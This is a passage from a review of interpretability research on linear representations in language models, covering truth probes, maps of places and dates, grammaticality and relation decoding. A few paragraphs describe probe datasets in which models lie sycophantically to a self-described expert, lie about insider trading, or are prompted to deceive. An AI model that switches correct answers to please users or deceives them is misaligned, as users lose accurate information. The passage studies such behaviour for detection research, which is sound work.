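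Bürger and colleagues' two directions explain the reversal. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the other's share was falling. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth. Bao and colleagues also probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, which may be why their probes failed on two of the six topics.

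Probes from a late layer still did not work on harder tasks. At layer 25, the single-fact probe transferred to negated facts, joined facts and two-city counting, which a model can do without really counting by checking whether both cities are in the named country. The probe did much worse on five-city counting. Even a probe fitted to two-city counting had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five cities, while one fitted to five cities reached 0.82. Further tests showed that the difficulty begins with three cities.

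Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. The probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three fact tasks, so it carried over from numbers to cities. But a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three operations. This is weaker evidence against a shared direction than the counting result, because true and false equations with several operations were hard to separate even with a probe fitted to them, and the model may not have computed the answers. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could solve the problems. They also note that the harder statements were longer.

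All four models had trouble with the harder counting tasks, so the limit is not specific to one model family, although the largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

### Telling the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three fact tasks, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in some layers. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions.

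The instruction also improved some transfers. The average AUROC of the one-operation arithmetic probe on the three fact tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.00. The two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly without an instruction, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, however, transfer from counting to facts improved most. Probes did not work on the hardest tasks with any instruction.

One possible explanation is that the instructed probe detects the answer the model is about to give. After "Answer:", a model that classifies a statement as true is likely to produce "yes" whether the statement is about cities or sums, so the tasks would share a direction. Two controls fit this explanation. Removing "Answer:" left the directions close to those found with no instruction, and placing "Answer:" after an unrelated opening sentence changed the directions but did not improve transfer. Probes with and without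 an instruction may therefore measure different things, even on the same statements.

### From general to specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has general truth directions, specific ones, and others in between that work on only some tasks. They tested this mainly in the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted to any one kind transferred well to the others.

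Two further datasets were much harder:

- Sycophantic lying: the model answers a science or mathematics question, then sees it again from a self-described expert who prefers a different answer. It counts as lying if it switches to that answer.
- Inverted expectations: the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as the lie, because it goes against what the user expects.

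Probes trained on the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these datasets. On the second dataset, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1, so these probes tracked neither consistently. A single probe fitted to all the datasets did well on all of them, so the model does have a direction that works across them, but training on the five ordinary kinds of truth was not enough to find it.

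Several truth directions work across domains. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to every domain at once, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another. Five mutually perpendicular directions found this way were accurate across domains. The first scored from 85% on logic to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. After removing these five and the directions shared by several domains, they still found directions that worked on one domain and were close to chance on the rest.

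Ying and colleagues also replaced ordinary cosine similarity with a version that takes account of how the activations vary. For probe weights a and b and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Suppose two probes have directions a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10), and the activations have a variance of 100 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, so the directions look almost opposite. The new measure is +0.98 because the second coordinate barely varies, so the two probes give nearly the same scores.

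The new measure, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, predicted transfer with an R-squared of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This undermines arguments that probes must detect different things because their weights are nearly perpendicular. But the measure doesn't explain why some probes transfer. If one probe is almost perfect on the test data, another whose scores closely match it will also do well.

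Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of untruth. Probes fitted to definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the post-trained versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Ying and colleagues found a similar change in Qwen2.5.

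The general direction was no better for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with domain-specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions. The general direction had been fitted partly to sycophancy data, and the sycophancy direction lowered the odds even more.

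### Typos, translations and context

If a probe fails on reworded text, the model may still separate true from false along another direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) checked this in ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by fitting new probes to altered statements. The alterations were typos and stray punctuation, changed word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish.

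In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. The AUROC fell as changes to the statements made the text less probable, but translation lowered it without making the text noticeably less probable. The model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse, so some of the drop may come from poorer understanding of the text rather than poorer representation of its truth. For example, a typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement.

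Negation did not affect the nonlinear probe after Haller and colleagues refitted it, which agrees with the two-direction account. With the nonlinear probe, Llama 3.1 70B lost separation fastest and Gemma 3 4B slowest, so model size did not help in the way Bao and colleagues' results might suggest.

Earlier text in the prompt can also change how a probe classifies the same statement. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues (2025) in which adding a premise before a statement was enough to change the result. Ying and colleagues cite a similar finding by Long and colleagues (2025), in which, when the prompt asked the model to deceive, the probes' outputs matched the answer it had been told to give. A direction fitted to isolated statements may therefore need retesting inside a conversation.

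### Why the results conflict

Whether the model reads a statement or writes an answer explains part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues supplied the answers and found transfer to new tasks, whereas Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers and found little transfer. But Bao and colleagues' statement probe helped to filter answers a model wrote, and the counting failures occurred with supplied statements. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by keeping the questions, model and layer the same and changing only who wrote the answer.

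Task difficulty explains the counting failures better than it explains why probes sometimes fail to transfer between mathematics and facts. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on simple word problems did not transfer to factual questions, but in Poulis and colleagues' experiment, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to facts. Both tasks are easy mathematics. The more obvious difference is that Azizian and colleagues' probes predicted whether the model's own answer was right, while Poulis and colleagues' probes classified equations the model had read as true or false.

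Layer choice largely explains the dispute about negation, since the same kind of probe can be reversed at layer 7 and accurate at layer 25. It explains much less of the disagreement about tasks. Azizian and colleagues found similar results at the last layer and three-quarters of the way through the model, and the counting failures persisted in late layers.

None of the three explains the failure on sycophancy. The label there depends on whether the model changed its answer to please the user, not on whether the answer is correct, so even a perfect detector of factual truth could miss sycophancy.

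## Places and dates

Latitude, longitude and dates are quantities, so a probe for them has to predict a number, which allows a more demanding test than separating true statements from false ones. If a model's activations contain something like a map, a linear formula should put places in roughly the right positions relative to one another, including places not used to fit it.

Early attempts had limited success. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard placed the names of 3,527 cities in short sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted linear probes to the activations to predict the cities' coordinates. Compared with a baseline that used shuffled coordinates, the average error was 36% lower for GPT-2, 45% lower for BERT, and 50% lower for Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. A larger BERT did slightly better than Word2Vec, at 56%, but when the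 probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec did better than every language model on cities. The predictions were off by 2,500–5,000 km on average, so they often identified the continent but little more.

### Six datasets in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used much larger models and about ten times as many places. They ran each name through the base Llama 2 models and six sizes of Pythia, recorded the activation at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge regression at every layer. The table gives the R-squared on new names at a relative depth of 0.6, averaged over latitude and longitude for places.

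| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 13B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
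| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, a neural network with 256 hidden units, did not improve R-squared by more than 0.02 over the linear probe at any model size. A linear formula can therefore recover nearly all the information about places and dates that this network can recover from the activations. Pythia did clearly worse than Llama 2, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to Pythia's smaller training set (300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2).

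Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of…" to the prompt made almost no difference to the probe's scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably. For headlines, the probe worked better at an added full stop than at the last word, much as Pythia stores sentiment at punctuation.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that they could have gotten their own result even if the model represented only which country a place is in. Suppose the model has one direction for "is in France" and another for "is in Japan". A probe could predict latitude well by giving the first direction a weight of 46 and the second a weight of 36, which are roughly the countries' latitudes. The map would then come from the labels used to fit the probe.

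To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then predicted the locations of its places. The error for each place was the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the 70B model, the error was 0.07 with the country included and 0.16 with it left out. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119).

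The probes usually put a country left out of their training data in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space. They point out that broader features could produce the same result, because a probe that has learned a weight for "is in Western Europe" can roughly place Belgium without being trained on any Belgian towns.

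A similar test checked whether cities and natural landmarks share directions. Leaving out a whole type of place raised the error in the 70B model only from 0.113 to 0.147. Songs, films and books shared directions less, and their error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

### The same probes on word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiments on world places and historical figures with static word embeddings instead of activations. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. Linear probes on three sets of embeddings reached an R-squared of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. These scores are well below Llama 2's, but they show that much of the information can be recovered from word co-occurrence.

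Places near each other tend to appear with similar words. In the GloVe word vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and the names of western places are closer to those of American universities such as Purdue.

Averaged word vectors also have a handicap, because they cannot distinguish places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. These results cover the names that have such a vector:

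| Representation | R-squared, latitude / longitude | Median error | R-squared, year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
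| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R-squared on coordinates and Llama 2's on year of death. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors. Large errors count heavily in R-squared, so Pythia presumably places most names much more accurately and a few very badly.

The comparison also favors the article vectors because someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out which Springfield a text refers to. The place names also came from Wikipedia. Llama 2's advantage does not come from its longer activations, since R-squared fell by only 0.01–0.02 when Barenholtz reduced them to 300 dimensions, the length of the static vectors.

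### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

Barenholtz then asked how much of each score came from putting a place in the right country. R-squared alone does not show this. Suppose two towns in one country lie at latitudes 10 and 14, and two in another lie at 50 and 54. A probe that predicts 14, 10, 54 and 50 reverses the order of the towns in each country, but its R-squared is still 0.96 because the countries are much farther apart than the towns within them.

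In the real data also, guessing the average position of each place's true country gives an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, knowing only the century of death gives an R-squared that rounds to 1.00.

To measure order within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. Guessing the country average scores zero on this measure. For latitude and longitude, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.23 in Llama 2 7B, 0.20 and 0.12 in Pythia, and 0.06 and 0.05 in GloVe. Within centuries, none of the three models exceeded 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide.

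This may understate how much the models encode about position within a country. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything a linear formula could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe could no longer tell countries apart, but the within-country correlations in Llama 2 rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had been fitted mainly to get the large distances right, so it missed some of the finer information.

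The United States dataset, which Barenholtz did not analyse, supports the same conclusion. Llama 2 7B reached 0.80 on it, and all of its places are in one country. But the problem could recur at the level of states. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) searched for any function of location that a linear formula could predict from Llama 2 7B's activations, and found functions that pick out many individual states. New York City has no divisions that large, and even the 70B model reached only 0.36 there.

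When Barenholtz left out entire continents, every representation predicted coordinates worse than guessing the average would, with an R-squared for latitude of −0.22 for Llama 2 and −0.03 for the article vectors. When he left out blocks of death years instead, Llama 2 reached 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The language models may therefore have a slightly better timeline than the static vectors, though 0.19 is far below the 0.78 that Llama 2 reached on a random split.

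These results are consistent with linearity, since coordinates can also be read linearly from static vectors. But they make a high probe score weaker evidence that the model has built a map, at least up to Llama 2 7B, the largest model Barenholtz tested.

### The same comparison for pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the method to two claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) had found a difference-in-means direction in 25 open models that separates sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear, other negative emotions and neutral events. The direction had an AUROC of 0.91–1.00 on new sentences. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85–0.88, while the best method using surface features such as keywords reached 0.73.

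The pain direction had also seemed distinct from fear, because their average cosine similarity was only 0.12. But Tagliabue and colleagues had subtracted a control group that included the fear sentences, which pushes the pain direction away from fear. When they measured both directions from neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58. In GloVe, it rose from 0.05 to 0.61.

The models had a clearer advantage over the word vectors on sentences about intense positive experiences. All 25 models separated these from sentences about pain, while the word vectors reached an AUROC of only 0.66–0.71.

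Barenholtz could not use the stories from Anthropic's study of emotion in Claude, so the comparison used 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5 7B had written from the same prompt, again without naming the emotion. Averaged word vectors still separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84–0.88, and identified the correct emotion in 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8% by chance. A direction made from the word for the emotion alone reached an AUROC of 0.75–0.80.

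Banning the word "grief" therefore does not remove the words that usually accompany grief. This fits Hollowell's finding that part of the positive–negative axis is already in Gemma's token vectors. Neither result explains away the steering experiments in Claude, because a static vector has no behaviour for steering to change.

### Changing the date or place inside a model

To check whether Llama 2 uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons, the units inside an MLP, whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tested.

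Setting neurons to zero gave less clear results. Zeroing one space neuron most harmed the model's predictions of "Europe" in phrases like "one of the oldest cities in Europe", as expected. For the two time neurons, however, most of the largest losses were on song and album titles, which suggests that these neurons do more than track dates.

Modell's experiment covered many more works: 1,400 songs, films and books. Modell fitted a curve through three dimensions of activation space, with a point for each year from 1950 to 2020, and used these points as steering vectors. Adding the vector for a target year at the end of a title made Llama 2 7B more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14 and disappeared by layer 20. This is good evidence that the model uses the date information, although the intervention moved activations along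 a curve rather than a single time direction. Modell did not steer location.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited representations of location in GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They changed a city's activation at layer 12 so that a probe's prediction moved towards or away from the city's true coordinates, then asked the model to name the country. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points when the prediction moved towards the true location, but fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, when it moved away.

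The large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction can ruin a prediction. A more specific test moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer. Those scores also came from a separate classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on the final layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions.

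### Other families and later models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, refitted the probe for world places to GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and several other families, and recovered coordinates to some extent from every model. In Pythia, errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appear more often in the training data, but did not correlate with a place's population. We would expect this pattern if the probes depend on how much text a model has seen about each country.

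In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) studied commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector. They used the difference in means between a few examples from opposite ends of a scale instead of fitting a regression. With only two pairs of places, the projections from a Google model correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude.

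The same method put American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in roughly chronological order. On daily news, it could order dates between those of its examples but not earlier or later ones. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects gradual changes in what the news is about rather than a general axis of time.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied models from newer families, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. They first trained the models further on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and used nonlinear probes, so their probing results do not show whether the original models have linear coordinates. Similarly, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe can recover coordinates after training on a synthetic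 map, but a nonlinear probe is more accurate.

In tests that use written answers instead of probes, newer models match coordinates to countries much more accurately than to cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B named the right country for a pair of coordinates 86.5% of the time and the right city 2.8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 96.5% and 23.0%. Part of the gap is unavoidable because there are far more cities than countries to choose from.

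### Why longitude is awkward

Linear probes don't account for longitude wrapping around at 180°. Two islands in Fiji can lie at 179° east and 179° west, a little over 200 km apart, but their labels are 179 and −179, so ordinary squared error treats confusing them as a mistake of 358 degrees. This problem affects some of the errors in Barenholtz's continent test. With Oceania left out, Pythia's median error was 181 degrees of longitude, although no two meridians are more than 180 degrees apart. Wrapping does not explain the whole failure, since the latitude predictions failed too.

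A degree of longitude is also half as long at a latitude of 60° as at the equator. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted probes that minimise the distance over the Earth's surface, and the resulting maps separated countries more clearly. This corrects the penalty, but a weighted sum still cannot rise steadily around the globe and then drop by 360° between two neighbouring islands with similar activations.

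The alternative is to predict a point on a circle. For longitude λ, the targets become cos λ and sin λ, so the two islands are at about (−1.00, 0.02) and (−1.00, −0.02), which are almost the same point. Adding latitude φ gives a point on a globe:

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

A linear probe can predict each of the three numbers, and the first two give the longitude as an angle. Whether longitude is "linear" depends on how the researcher codes it, as with black and white pieces in Othello. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B, which raises the same issue.

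The ordinary coding does little harm to maps of the Earth, because the 180° line runs mostly through the Pacific and few places in the dataset lie near it. In Llama 2 7B, R-squared is 0.88 for both latitude and longitude. A high score therefore does not show whether the model's map is flat or closes into a loop.

Feuerstein and colleagues looked for a loop by splitting longitude into three arcs. The arc from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan gave the best ordering, with a correlation of 0.93. But they defined a separate direction for each arc, so each could be well ordered even if the three didn't form a loop.

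The night sky is a better test, because wherever we cut it to make a flat chart, stars lie on both sides of the cut. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) compares a flat chart with a sphere using the main directions of variation in the residual stream. The coordinate that jumps at the edge of a flat chart explained none of the distances between stars, which rules out a flat chart in those directions and favours a sphere.

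## Grammar, categories and factual relations

Probes for sentiment, truth and location work to some degree in almost every model researchers have tried. Results for other concepts are less consistent. In GPT-J, a linear formula can recover a country's capital from the activations, but it can't recover a company's chief executive, even when the model names that person correctly. Such failures help researchers learn what linear structure depends on.

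### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Linguists often test language models on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Critics object that probability also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the event is. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) therefore looks for grammaticality in the activations of 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

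Researchers fitted mass-mean probes to 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, using the last layer's activation at the final punctuation mark. They tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs on topics ranging from subject–verb agreement to the placement of words like "ever".

For each model, Li and Kim fitted 100 probes to different random samples and compared them with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a set as a success if the real probes were significantly more accurate than the shuffled ones and beat them by at least five percentage points on average. They chose this margin after probing the token just before the error, where the two sentences are still equally grammatical, and finding that the difference never exceeded three points.

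By this standard, the probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%) in Pythia-14m, 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B, and at least 27 in every other model. The standard is low, since a probe can meet it with 56% accuracy. Successful probes for English averaged about 67% accuracy in five of the strongest models. So the 94% is the share of constructions with a detectable signal, and the probes still misclassified many individual sentences.

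Li and Kim could not explain why some constructions were undetectable across models. Probability detected certain contrasts better than the probes did in nearly all models, but the probes did better on others. Li and Kim used only the last layer and a very simple probe, so a failed probe does not rule out a linear representation elsewhere in the model.

Where the probes worked, they worked across different kinds of error. Li and Kim took 40 of the sets, fitted a probe to each and tested each probe on all 40. The success rate ranged from 7.8% in Pythia-14m to 94.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding cases where the training and test sets concerned the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

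Probability does not explain the result either. Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Grammar probes sometimes responded to other properties, such as plausibility and truth, but they succeeded on only 11.2% of the datasets for those properties, compared with 55.9% when the training and test datasets both concerned grammar.

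Transfer to other languages varied more between models. In two Llama 3 models, probes fitted to English worked almost as well on French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin as probes fitted to those languages. This happened much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim did not steer or ablate the direction, so we don't know whether any of the models use it to write grammatical text.

### One map for each relation

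Grammaticality has two values, but a relation such as "plays the instrument" links many people to many instruments. The arithmetic king − man + woman treats a relation as the same vector offset for every pair. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a more flexible formula, an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector.

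In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the end of "Miles Davis" in an intermediate layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps separate the two. Hernandez and colleagues replaced them all with

o ≈ βWs + b

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W directly from the model, without training it. W is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The constant b is the average of o − Ws. If s and o were single numbers, with o = 7 and a slope of 3 at s = 2, the formula would be o = 3s + 1, which predicts o = 13 at s = 4. That prediction is accurate only if the model's own function is nearly straight between the two points. The slopes measured this way were too shallow, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant β, which was 2.25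 for GPT-J.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations in GPT-J, including facts, common sense, word forms and stereotypes, using only subjects for which the model gave the right answer. For 48% of the relations, an affine map from the subject's representation to the object's predicted the same first token as the model for most subjects. The map matched the model about 93% of the time for superlatives, 84–87% for capitals and 41–46% for people's occupations, depending on the prompt's wording. For company chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J had named 69 of them correctly. Adding a fixed vector to the subject's representation (o ≈ s + b) did much worse overall than the affine map, so a relation may still be linear when word-vector arithmetic fails on it.

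To test whether the model uses this linear structure, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map. If o and o′ are the final activations for Miles Davis and the guitarist Cat Stevens, then adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the earlier activation for Miles Davis should make the model predict "guitar". They used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions W barely responds to. These edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average, while the forward map matched the model's answer only 59% of the time. A map can therefore work for steering even when it often fails to reproduce the model's answers. The 81% partly reflects tuning, since Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the inverse for each relation to make the edits as effective as possible.

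The maps could also recover facts when the model's output was wrong. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that Oslo is the capital of England, GPT-J almost always repeated it. Its top prediction was correct on 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while applying the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer on 54%.

The same relations tended to be linear in different models. The rank correlation between the relations' scores was 0.85 for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 for GPT-J and the first-generation Llama 13B, and 0.58 for GPT-2 XL and Llama. Each model had its own separately fitted maps, so these correlations are not evidence that the maps themselves correspond across models.

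### How often two names occur together

Hernandez and colleagues got their worst results on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggested that there may be too many possible names for a model to encode linearly at a single layer.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found another candidate in the training data. They fitted the same kind of map to factual relations in GPT-J and in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training text and counted how often each subject and its answer, such as France and Paris, appeared in the same sequence.

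The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the success rate of edits based on its map. Counting only the subjects gave 0.66, and counting only the answers gave 0.59. Above a certain average count, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

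The two larger models needed fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The stage of training made little difference. Merullo and colleagues examined OLMo at eight points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and relations that had passed the threshold by the first point usually already had a good map then.

A model can also give correct answers without a good map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. Some relations below the thresholds were also linear, so the thresholds are not strict.

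The link between frequency and linearity was strong enough to carry over from one model to another. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to predict word counts from the quality of OLMo's maps, then applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on different data. Its estimates of how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's training data were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression based on GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

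Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered text, so none of this shows that frequency causes linearity. Their explanation is also compatible with Hernandez and colleagues' explanation, because a relation with thousands of possible answers tends to have many rare pairs. Training a model on text that mentions chief executives more often but covers the same number of companies would test the effect of frequency separately from that of the number of possible answers.

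### Facts that appear only in the prompt

Training frequency cannot explain how a model retrieves a fact that appears only in the prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and asked what one of the people eats. Switching the question from Alice to Bob changed the activation at the end of the prompt in almost the same direction whatever the names were. Reversing the order of the facts reversed that direction. The direction therefore reflects whether the question concerns the first or second fact, and depends little on the person named.

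Zhou averaged these changes over many lists and added the average to the activation for a question about a new list of four facts. If the vector pointed from the first fact to the second, the model should answer with the second fact of the new list. This worked 84.1% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at most 0.01% for random vectors. Replacing the activation with the one for the intended question worked more than 90% of the time in all three models, so adding the average change reproduces most of the effect of replacement in Qwen but much less of it in Llama.

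### Categories within categories

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, applied Hernandez and colleagues' method to hierarchies (for example, Cairo is in Egypt, which is in Northern Africa, which is in Africa), with a separate map for each level. Running a map backwards from "Egypt" gives a direction for "part of Egypt". To classify a place, they chose the direction that had the largest dot product with its activation. They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For example, they tested location maps on Asia and Africa after fitting them to Europe, the Americas and Oceania.

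In the table, the first number is the share of items assigned to the right category. The second is the share of edits that made the model give a new category a higher probability than the original one.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
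| People | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

Reading concepts replicated across both model families much better than steering did. For organisms, Qwen3 14B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, but edits to it succeeded less than a quarter as often. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations Qwen3 14B uses to predict words may not be linear.

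Predictions at different levels can also contradict one another because each level has its own map. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives) but classified them as fish.

The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted them to about 150–250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000–5,000. These dimensions differed between domains. A map fitted to one domain often classified items from another fairly well, but edits across domains were much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains.

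Sakata and colleagues argue that the domains nonetheless have a similar structure. They compared the shapes formed by the category directions, ignoring where the shapes lie in the space. The distance between two hierarchical domains was typically 0.3–2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. This comparison is less convincing than the edits because some of the similarity may come from the processing. The category directions had gone through the inverse map, averaging and rescaling, whereas the nouns' activations came straight from the model.

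### Right angles and random vectors

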